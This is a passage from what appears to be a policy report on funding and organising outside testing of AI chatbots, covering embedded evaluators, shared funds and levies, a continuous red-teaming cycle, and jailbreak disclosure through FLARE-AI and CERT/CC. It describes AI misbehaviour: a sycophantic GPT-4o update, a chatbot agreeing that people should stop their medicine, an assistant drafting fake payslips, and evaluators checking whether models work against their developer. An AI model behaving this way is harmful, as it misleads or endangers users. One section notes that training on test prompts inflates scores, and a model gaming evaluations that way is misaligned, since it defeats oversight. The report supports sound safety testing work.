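METR takes no money from OpenAI, but it's unclear from reports of the agreements whether the other three receive any. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz writes that its project looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned this down, which is some evidence that it values its independence, but OpenAI could make another offer.

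Apollo's publication rules are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rules about staff are stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish this unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who isn't on the approved list, so the employee can't speak freely.

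Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. Mother Jones's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support most of the criticism.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He didn't understand why this was necessary, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. OpenAI apparently dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, so they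 aren't neutral observers. But whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, which is reasonable when the same few organisations work for several companies.

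Secrecy justifies company laptops, confidentiality agreements and some redactions. It is a weaker reason for the company to choose whom the assessors talk to, because assessors who have signed a confidentiality agreement can hear secrets without publishing them. Anthropic also has commercial secrets and competitors, and it describes METR's access as employee-like.

### What this means for products already in use

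These projects mostly concern models that the public hasn't used. OpenAI describes its first assessments as focusing on training and internal use, and METR's project covers a single training run. METR's Hugging Face investigation also examined agents in an internal test. Apollo will have access to some public models, but it will look for signs that they work against OpenAI, which is a different problem from giving dangerous or flattering advice to customers.

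Transluce's project is the most likely of OpenAI's four to help ordinary users. If an outside team had reviewed what OpenAI's tests covered before the faulty GPT-4o update, it could have noticed that none was specifically for sycophancy. But a six-week review wouldn't catch a flaw introduced by an update after the review ended.

Faculty's brief at Anthropic is broader. Red-teaming and testing safeguards could cover Claude as customers use it, and Accenture knows a lot about how businesses use AI. Whether Faculty tests released products repeatedly will depend on details that Anthropic says it is still working out.

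A tester of a released chatbot needs much less from the developer than an embedded evaluator does, since anyone can open an account. If each test conversation cost 10 cents, a non-profit could run 100,000 of them for $10,000 without asking for free access. The developer couldn't limit its days on site or choose whom it spoke to, as it could with an embedded evaluator. But the developer could still close the account, so the tester would need a safe harbour. To find out how many real users had met a flaw it found, the tester would also need the company's logs, which the company would still control.

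## Could a shared fund or levy pay instead?

Anthropic chose Accenture as its evaluator and is funding the work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would choose the testers, pay them and move them to another company every few years. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a talk in which the speaker stated the rule as "auditees can pay but not select". He thought almost any explicit policy would be better than drifting into dependence on the companies' money, as financial auditors have. A similar rule was part of the package of reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

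Anthropic accepts much of this in principle. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, three months before the Accenture deal, Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggested government or pooled funding, perhaps through a common industry fund. The framework gives no contribution rate and says only that rules "could" include a common fund. It also concentrates on four catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a fund on those terms wouldn't pay anyone to check how a chatbot treats suicidal users.

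### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, set out a fuller design, which they call the AI Assessment Fund. It would work roughly like this:

1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, brings the companies together and provides the first money.
2. Each company contributes, for instance, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. (Capital spending goes on lasting assets such as data centres.) Charities can add to the fund.
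3. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
4. The fund sets the conditions for testers. They need a record of red-teaming and strong internal security, and they choose from a list of approved methods that changes with the technology.
5. The fund selects and pays the testers. Companies give them enough access to do the work, perhaps inside a secure environment that protects the model's weights.
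6. After a set period, a tester who has been working with one company moves on. The UK has a similar rule for the auditors of listed companies.
7. Testers can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

The last step is the weakest because a voluntary fund cannot fine anyone, and a company expelled for retaliating would no longer have to contribute. The sanctions would need a law or a binding contract behind them.

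Rotation depends on how many testers qualify. With five testers, five developers and two-year terms, each tester can move to the next developer when a term ends and not return to the same one for eight years. If only two of the five can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, those two could swap developers, and each would be back after two years. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to work with several evaluators at once, each expert in a different risk, which would leave even fewer testers to rotate.

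A fund also doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies to become testers often can't sell their shares right away, so they may still own part of a company they are examining. Other testers may hope to be hired by an AI company. Anthropic's framework suggests that evaluators disclose their shareholdings and wait for a period before taking a job with a developer, and a fund could make both a condition of payment.

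### What would each company pay?

Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, which is 0.05% of capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The low end is rounded up from $9.5 million.

The figures for 2026 are much higher. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the four companies' plans after their first-quarter results. At 0.05%, they would pay $362.5 million in total, or about $91 million each on average. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion, so it would pay $110 million.

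These are upper limits, because total capital spending also pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, while the proposed rate applies only to spending on general-purpose AI. If 60% of the $725 billion went to general-purpose AI, the four would pay $217.5 million. The companies would have to supply the real percentage, and they would have a reason to keep it low.

A bigger problem is that a formula based on capital spending misses some of the most important companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and rent is a running cost. Under a strict reading, Amazon could pay more than Anthropic because Amazon owns the data centres, even if Anthropic's model needed the testing. The formula would work better if it counted all spending on AI computing power, whether rented or bought.

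It is also unclear why the cost of testing should follow the cost of data centres. The largest contribution has roughly doubled in a year, but a company that builds twice as many data centres doesn't therefore need twice as much testing. Four companies would pay a total of $362.5 million, about five times the $71 million that METR raised in commitments over six months, and the few organisations able to do the work would struggle to spend it well. It seems better to work out what the testing costs and then divide the bill. A fixed percentage would, however, avoid renegotiating the budget every year with companies pressing for a cut.

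### What happened when companies pooled their money

Developers already have a small shared fund. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with four donors, committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The donors included Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, both Anthropic investors. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund with help from a committee that included outside experts and people from AI companies.

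The fund's first grants, in April 2024, went to researchers it had approached, and later rounds were to be open to anyone. The grants were for research on new ways to evaluate AI models, including red-teaming, and only on versions already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. So industry money has paid outsiders to study released models, though these grants did not cover regular checks of particular products.

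The second round was slow. Its call for proposals closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, but the Forum didn't announce the results until December. While applicants were waiting, OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Of more than 100 applicants, 11 received grants totaling over $5 million, or roughly $450,000 on average, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grantees included Apollo Research, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Faculty, all of which also test models for developers. Faculty's grant was for automated red-teaming for biological risks.

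By then the fund had lost its independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which the contributing companies had founded, took over. There is no sign that the Forum has steered grants towards friendly testers. But the separation between the companies and the money had lasted less than two years and ended because one non-profit shut down. A permanent fund would need a rule for replacing its administrator.

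In December 2025 the Forum still described the fund as having over $10 million, the same figure as at its launch, and planned to spend what was left on narrow projects. The fund may not have grown because companies preferred to hire testers themselves. Another likely reason is that each company benefits from a shared fund whether or not it pays. Suppose five companies sell chatbots, and every $10 million in the fund brings $30 million in benefits, such as greater public trust, which the five share equally. If all five put in $10 million, each comes out $20 million ahead. If one stops paying, it still receives $24 million in benefits from the other four contributions, so it is $4 million better off than if it had paid. If all five stop paying for this reason, the fund will be empty.

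The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and collect fees from companies that opt in. This plan has the same difficulty unless opting in gives a company something it can't get for free, such as a certificate that banks and hospitals ask for before they buy. Without such a benefit, the fee has to be compulsory.

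### A progressive tax on AI revenue

In their Fast Company Middle East article, Bartolo and colleagues suggest one compulsory version, a tax on revenue from AI products whose rate rises with company size. The money would help pay for government-sponsored red-teaming. They don't propose rates, but in an invented example, a company might pay nothing on its first $100 million of annual AI revenue, 0.05% on revenue between $100 million and $10 billion, and 0.1% on anything above that.

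| AI revenue | Tax | Tax as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Nothing | 0% |
| $200 million | $50,000 | 0.025% |
| $10 billion | $4.95 million | About 0.05% |
| $50 billion | $44.95 million | About 0.09% |

The company with $50 billion in revenue pays $4.95 million on the middle band and $40 million on the $40 billion above it. A start-up with $200 million would pay $50,000, which it could easily afford, whereas a $5 million testing programme of its own would take 2.5% of its revenue. Because each rate applies only to the revenue inside its band, no company faces a sudden large bill for growing slightly. New York's law does create such a jump, because it applies in full once revenue passes $500 million.

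The hard part of a levy on AI revenue is deciding which revenue counts. Google puts AI answers in its search results and earns money from the advertisements around them. Microsoft sells AI features bundled with its office software. Each could argue that customers were paying mostly for something else. Total revenue is much harder to disguise, but a levy on it would also cover sales unrelated to AI, such as shoes sold by Amazon.

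A revenue tax also doesn't reward safety. Two companies with the same revenue would pay the same tax, even if only one of their chatbots flattered people in distress. The money would go to the government, so a later legislature could spend it on something else unless the law reserved it for testing.

### Fees that regulators already charge

Several industries pay for their own supervision. These schemes show that compulsory fees can work, but most pay only for the supervisor, and the company still has to hire whoever examines it in detail.

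Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including more than $4 million for a typical application to sell a new drug. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees should achieve, and the FDA sets the rates each year. The FDA's own scientists review the drugs, so companies pay for an examiner they can't choose, which is close to what Koivula and Tlaie want.

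Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a company to run further safety studies on a drug already on sale. The company pays for the study and normally chooses the researchers, while the FDA decides what question they must answer and by when. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to find out how often its chatbot encourages self-harm. The regulator could also check the method before the work begins, but the developer would still choose who reads the transcripts.

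The law passed after Enron's collapse created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies fund the board in proportion to their market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, approves its budget. Each company still hires its own auditor, but the board's inspectors choose which audits to check. A similar levy for AI would pay people to recheck the testers' work, which would cost much less than paying for all the testing.

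The EU's Digital Services Act uses both a levy and direct payment. The European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them, and divides the bill according to their average monthly users, as SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) explains. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. They choose their own auditors, but an auditor can't audit the same company for more than 10 years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

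Charging developers for testing after release in proportion to their users makes more sense than charging them in proportion to their capital spending, because harms such as bad advice grow with the number of users. If testing three chatbots cost $60 million a year and they had 500 million, 80 million and 20 million users, their developers would pay $50 million, $8 million and $2 million. But the Act also caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Copying that cap would be a mistake for AI, because a developer can have hundreds of millions of users and still lose money.

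Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *General Court issued ruling annulling European Commission's decision setting Meta's supervisory fee*, the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The court didn't reject the idea of charging platforms, and it kept the fees in force temporarily, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) press release. Anyone drafting an AI levy should expect large companies to challenge the formula and put it in the law itself.

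New York will soon have a levy on AI developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The Department of Financial Services will charge these shares "pro rata", but the Act doesn't specify the basis for dividing the cost. If two developers with revenues of $50 billion and $1 billion split a cost of $10 million, the smaller one would pay $5 million under equal shares and about $196,000 under shares based on revenue.

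The levy covers the regulator's costs, and the Act doesn't require outside testing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill would have made large developers hire third-party auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement. Legislators added the levy only in the final version.

| Scheme | Who sets the amount? | Who picks the examiner? |
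|---|---|---|
| US drug application fees | The FDA, under a law that Congress renews every five years | The FDA, which uses its own staff |
| US drug studies after approval | Nobody; the company pays whatever the study costs | Normally the company |
| US levy for the audit regulator | The regulator, with the SEC's approval | The regulator for inspections, the company for the audit itself |
| EU platform supervision fee | The European Commission, up to a legal cap | The Commission |
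| EU platform audits | The company and its auditor | The company |
| New York's AI levy (from January 2027) | The Department of Financial Services | Nobody, as there is no outside testing |

An industry standards body may offer another way to pay for testing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September 2026 to test advanced models, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, who cites CNN. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. The Authority's members pay for it, and its staff examine them. But the companies were discussing tests before deployment, so the plan would have to be extended to cover products in use.

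### How a shared fund could fail

Large contributors could dominate a fund even if the fund chose the testers. Suppose two companies with $50 billion each in AI revenue and ten with $200 million each pay the hypothetical tax. The two large companies would provide $89.9 million of the $90.4 million raised. If the fund were voluntary, either could halve the budget by leaving, so the administrator would hesitate to send it a critical tester. A compulsory levy removes that threat, though the two could still lobby for a lower rate. Setting the budget for several years at a time and giving contributors no vote on who gets the work would help limit their influence.

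Competitors that pool money voluntarily risk breaking antitrust law, because they could use the fund to agree on how little to do. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help with this. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI developers could get into similar trouble if they promised one another not to do more than the fund's tests. A levy set by law carries less of this risk, because the companies don't agree on the amount among themselves.

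Developers of open-weight models might pay very little under a levy on AI revenue, because they earn no direct revenue from the copies people download. The levy could instead charge cloud hosts that sell access to those models. The fund could also test an open-weight model without its developer's cooperation, since anyone can download it.

A levy can reach foreign developers that have local customers. TikTok's parent company is Chinese, but the Commission sent its bill to TikTok's Irish subsidiary. New York's law likewise covers any frontier model deployed in the state, wherever its developer is based. A company that publishes its model's weights from abroad and has no local office or customers could probably ignore a levy.

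Funding from a single industry can also change an examiner's priorities. The FDA's agreements with drug companies include deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed some of the data. If AI developers paid for a testing body and negotiated its targets, they would probably ask for speed too. A body that had promised to finish each check within a week might stop looking for flaws that take a month to find.

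The fund's income could also fall when the industry cuts spending. A fund that takes 0.05% of capital spending would lose half its income if companies halved that spending, even if just as many people kept using their chatbots. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thinks evaluators need "a viable business model". A fund could offer them steadier work if it saved part of its income in good years.

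Testers would also need other sources of funding in case they fell out with the fund. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 documents that developers published about their models. Developers had done 68% of them in-house, and the same small group of charities, companies and governments kept appearing as funders of the outside evaluators. One big industry fund might reduce the number of funders further, and a tester who upset its administrator could lose most of its income at once. Charities such as those that support METR would therefore still be useful, even if the fund paid for most of the work.

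Finally, people would argue about who ran the fund. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about disasters caused by AI. An administrator from the same circles would face the same criticism. If the government ran the fund, a new president could change its priorities, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. If testers were chosen at random from a published list, the administrator would have less to decide but would still choose who gets onto the list.

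## How could a continuous testing programme be run?

Money for testing, whether it comes from a developer, a shared fund or a levy, only helps if somebody uses it to find flaws and then checks that the repairs work. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want organisations to track the flaws that testers find, rank them by risk, repair them and verify that the repairs cause no new problems. Without this, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They don't expect an organisation to fix everything, so whoever ranks the flaws strongly influences which ones get repaired.

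### One round of testing for one chatbot

The table shows what one round of a continuous programme might look like for a public chatbot that its developer updates every two weeks. Most of the deadlines are suggestions, but two come from existing practice. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates software repairs, normally publishes a flaw after 45 days.

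| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | The developer's safety staff, with outside experts | Every three months, and before any new feature |
| Test | Programs and staff testers, with contractors for specialist topics | After every material change, before all users get it, and otherwise weekly |
| Take outside reports | Staff who run a public channel | Reply within three business days |
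| Reproduce the flaw | A staff tester | Five business days, or 24 hours if someone may be in danger |
| Grade it | Someone who didn't build the product | The day after the tester reproduces it |
| Repair it | The developer's engineers | 24 hours for the worst flaws, if only by withdrawing a feature, and 45 days for the rest |
| Retest | Someone who didn't make the repair | Before the repair goes live, and again 30 days later |
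| Publish | The developer or a clearinghouse | 45 days after the report |

An easy way to choose the first risks to test is to write at least one test for each promise the developer has published about the product's behaviour. Such a test might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Testers also need some time to try whatever they like, because planned tests only cover harms that somebody has foreseen.

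A material change is one that could alter what the product does for its users, such as new weights, new standing instructions, a looser content filter or a connection to users' email. A rule that required new tests only for new weights would not have covered the looser refusals in GPT-Rosalind-6. A company that decides for itself what is material will be tempted to call most changes minor. It seems safer to run cheap automated tests after every change, so that the company decides only whether to run the expensive tests by people.

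The product also needs testing when the developer hasn't changed it, because attackers keep inventing jailbreaks. A credible outside report, a jump in flagged conversations or a successful attack on a competitor's model should each trigger a new round of tests. Regularly scheduled tests catch flaws that these triggers miss. If a flaw starts at a random time and causes 1,000 failures a week, weekly tests capable of detecting it will find it after an average of three and a half days, or about 500 failures. Monthly tests will find it after an average of about 15 days, or 2,100 failures.

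Now suppose that an update on 1 March makes the chatbot too ready to agree with people who want to stop taking prescribed medicine. The automated tests contain no such conversations in Portuguese, so they miss the problem. On 4 March a nurse in Lisbon reports one. To reproduce it, the tester needs to know which version she used and whether she used the developer's app or another company's product. *FLARE-AI* reports that developers say they need these details, but most reporting forms identify the system only by the model's name.

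The tester repeats the conversation 100 times in each language, and the chatbot agrees 12 times in Portuguese and twice in English. A grader then decides how bad this is. FLARE-AI's form has separate grades for harm to individuals and harm to society, because academics had pointed out that sycophancy can look minor in one conversation and still be severe at scale. This flaw would get a high grade on both, since stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous and many people ask about them. The developer restores the previous version on 6 March while its engineers repair the new one.

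The rarer the flaw, the more retesting its repair needs. The flaw appeared in 12% of Portuguese conversations, so if the repair did nothing, 25 of them would all come out clean only 4% of the time (0.88^25). In English it appeared in 2%, so 25 conversations would all come out clean 60% of the time (0.98^25), and the tester needs about 150. A rough rule for the number of conversations is three divided by the original failure rate. The tester should also ask ordinary questions about medicine, because a chatbot that refused to discuss medicine would pass the retest too. The Portuguese conversation is then added to the automated tests, and the developer publishes a short account by 18 April.

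The law also sets deadlines, but most, like those in Illinois's SB 315, are for reporting, and a case like this one might not trigger any. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, has had reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, has proposed voluntary guidelines called SAFE (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). Companies that adopt them would have four business days to report an incident to a shared exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to legal and security limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

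### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

A company can run this cycle for its own product, but it has little reason to warn competitors when a jailbreak works on their models too. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share such information, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. In the longer run they want a clearinghouse, run by a third party, with four functions:

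1. It takes reports from users and researchers all year round, after checking who they are, under NDAs that allow them to publish later.
2. It grades every report against one standard, which it writes with input from the developers. Outside specialists check whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
3. It tells all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and gives them a limited period to make repairs before anyone publishes. It also helps developers share defences, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
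4. It helps finders publish their work with credit, pays them a bounty from the developers' money, and publishes figures on how often testers find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take.

CERT/CC is the model for this. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set up the original team on 14 November 1988, after the Morris worm had spread across the early internet, according to Communications of the ACM. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that it has accepted reports of software flaws since then. But it began as an emergency service for attacks in progress and only later developed contact with software makers about flaws, as the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* explains. An AI clearinghouse could probably grow in the same way, starting with the worst jailbreaks.

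When a researcher reports a flaw, CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to help. If it accepts, it contacts the software maker and starts planning to publish. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a repair exists, but CERT/CC tells software makers that the 45 days run from its first attempt to contact them. It will negotiate the date, and it may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. The researcher gets credit, but the policy doesn't mention payment.

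CERT/CC's deadline gives companies a reason to fix flaws, because ignoring a report won't stop the flaw from becoming public. The NDAs on the biology bounties give developers less reason to fix a jailbreak, because the finder may never be allowed to talk about it.

However, 45 days may be too short for some AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer periods and more coordination for flaws that nobody can fully repair. They would treat such a flaw as a class and record each working attack as a separate case, so developers could block known attacks while the class stayed open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a "reasonable" time to repair. This is more flexible than CERT/CC's rule, but a slow company could dispute what counts as reasonable. One compromise is to publish the affected product and the severity after 45 days, and withhold the working prompts until the developer has blocked them,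 or permanently if they would help someone make a weapon.

A clearinghouse also has problems. It would hold a collection of unrepaired jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. It would depend on developers for the bounty money, and the grading standard might be lenient because developers helped with it. Identity checks would make it harder for criminals to get in but would put off people who want to stay anonymous. Only three of the 12 existing reporting systems that the FLARE-AI researchers surveyed accept anonymous reports.

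The most likely problem is too many reports. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the 2023 DEF CON exercise, warned that systems like this can be flooded with reports that aren't serious. CERT/CC already declines some valid reports because they are minor or it lacks the resources. Software security staff also have a growing workload. The CVE programme, which gives software flaws their identification numbers, recorded 48,171 flaws in 2025, and a Cisco engineer forecast about 70,000 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). At a forum in July, participants said that AI is adding to the work at every stage, from sorting reports to making repairs (CVE Program, 2026).

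Gold Eagle, a new US clearinghouse that the White House created under an executive order, handles flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It wouldn't normally deal with a jailbreak. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government had overpromised, though the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

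### How FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC

On 1 July 2026 a group of researchers released FLARE-AI, a free website and open-source program for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. It carries out part of the clearinghouse's first function. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that a researcher may now need a day or more to fill in the forms to warn a dozen organisations. The forms they surveyed had between seven and 53 fields.

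FLARE-AI users first answer three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the website directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even holding the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise they fill in a form with up to 30 fields, six of which are compulsory. The website then produces a machine-readable report and suggests organisations to send it to. It doesn't store the reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target than a clearinghouse would be.

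If the user chooses CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE, its platform for managing software flaws. Staff there and in the Software Engineering Institute's AI security team review it and, if they think it justified, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a note, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. That would help a bank that didn't know its supplier's model was vulnerable. But CERT/CC specialises in security, so it seems more likely to take up a report of a jailbreak than one about the chatbot that agrees with people who want to stop their medicine.

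AI companies have helped to design FLARE-AI, but it is much less clear whether they have agreed to receive its reports. The researchers consulted 49 experts, including nine from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to the paper, several organisations have committed to take reports through the system, but its text doesn't name them. At the launch, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the demonstration version could deliver reports to only "a few organizations". A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the system as depending on whether developers choose to engage. The researchers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

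A company that doesn't take part can still receive a report through CERT/CC, but nobody can make it respond. A bill that three members of the House of Representatives announced in June would make the system more official by requiring NIST to write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database, according to Knight. Stanford CRFM's earlier *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended a coordination centre. It also recommended that companies widen their bounties beyond security to safety and trustworthiness, which is closer to what users of a consumer chatbot need.

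### What programs can repeat and what still needs people

In automated red-teaming, one program writes prompts, sends them to the product and rewrites the ones that fail, while another grades the replies. This is much cheaper than using people. A tester who costs $400,000 a year and works 1,800 hours costs about $222 an hour. At six conversations an hour, each conversation costs $37, compared with perhaps 10 cents for an automated one.

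Programs can also be better than people at some kinds of attack. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges in attacking language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, though only 5.2% of the people used automation. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times faster than automated approaches.

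People chose whether to automate, so the more skilled attackers may have done so more often, which would exaggerate automation's advantage. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, the AI security company that ran the challenges. Each challenge had a definite solution, so a program could tell at once whether it had won. A program can also check for leaked passwords this way, but not whether a reply would help somebody in distress, which even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about.

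Programs are therefore best at repeating what people have already worked out. They can try every known jailbreak after an update, reword each one a hundred ways, and check whether earlier fixes still work. People still have to notice new kinds of harm, as the nurse did, and judge how serious they are. People are also needed for languages and cultures that the programs handle badly. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing of AI models is still in English.

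Automated tests still need people to check the results. If a program marks 50,000 replies and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, testers have about 500 false alarms to read. At five minutes each, that takes one tester about 42 hours, or a working week. Testers should also keep some prompts from the engineers and replace them regularly, because training the model on the test prompts can raise its score without making it safer.

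### Deployers, released weights and private conversations

The cycle is harder to run when a deployer changes the model. Suppose a bank's assistant helps a customer write a fake payslip for a loan application. The flaw could come from the developer's model or from the bank's instructions. To find out, a tester can send the same request 100 times each to the assistant and the unmodified model. If both fail about equally often, the developer should repair the model. If only the assistant fails, the bank should look at what it added.

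A repair may not reach the bank, because developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model so that their products don't change without warning. The developer could repair its own chatbot while the bank's assistant went on writing payslips. Its contract with the bank should require the developer to report serious flaws to the bank and set a date for switching off the old version. The contract should also require the bank to rerun a standard set of tests whenever it changes the assistant's instructions or tools, and to report the failures without including its customers' data.

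When a developer has released a model's weights, no repair can reach every copy. The developer can still warn the companies that host the model, give them a filter to put around it and publish an improved version. Suppose hosts account for 80% of the model's use and all of them install the filter within a week. That is a good result if the flaw is that the model flatters users, but it is close to useless if the flaw lets people get instructions for a biological weapon, because an attacker can use an unfiltered copy.

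A longer embargo doesn't solve this either, because it gives the hosts more time but doesn't protect the other copies. For the most dangerous flaws, the clearinghouse should warn hosts and governments, keep the method secret and continue to list the flaw as unrepaired. A developer that marked it as fixed because it had released a better version would be misleading the public.

Monitoring real use has a different drawback, because somebody has to read people's conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a dangerous reply, staff would have to read about 15,000 randomly chosen conversations to estimate that rate to within half its value with 95% confidence. Nearly all of them would be harmless, and many would be private.

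The company can have a program read the conversations first and show staff only a sample of the ones it flags, with the names removed. But someone's illness, job and home town may together identify them even without a name, and the program will miss kinds of harm that nobody has taught it to recognise. Asking users for permission is fairer, but the people with the most sensitive conversations may be the least likely to agree, and their conversations matter most for checking how the product affects mental health.

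It would be better to use testers' own accounts to find flaws, and to search the logs only to count how often a known flaw occurs. A program can do most of the counting, and the company can limit who sees the matches and how long it keeps them. User reports help too. FLARE-AI has an optional field for the session's identifier, which lets the developer find the one conversation the reporter chose to share. If a deployer has promised its customers that nobody will read their conversations, testing and user reports may be the only evidence.

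### A $10 million budget

An invented annual budget shows roughly what a programme like this might cost.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten testers at $400,000 each | $4 million |
| Fifty bounties at $20,000 each | $1 million |
| Computing and outside contracts | $5 million |
| Total | $10 million |

This is 1% of revenue for a product that earns $1 billion a year and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion.

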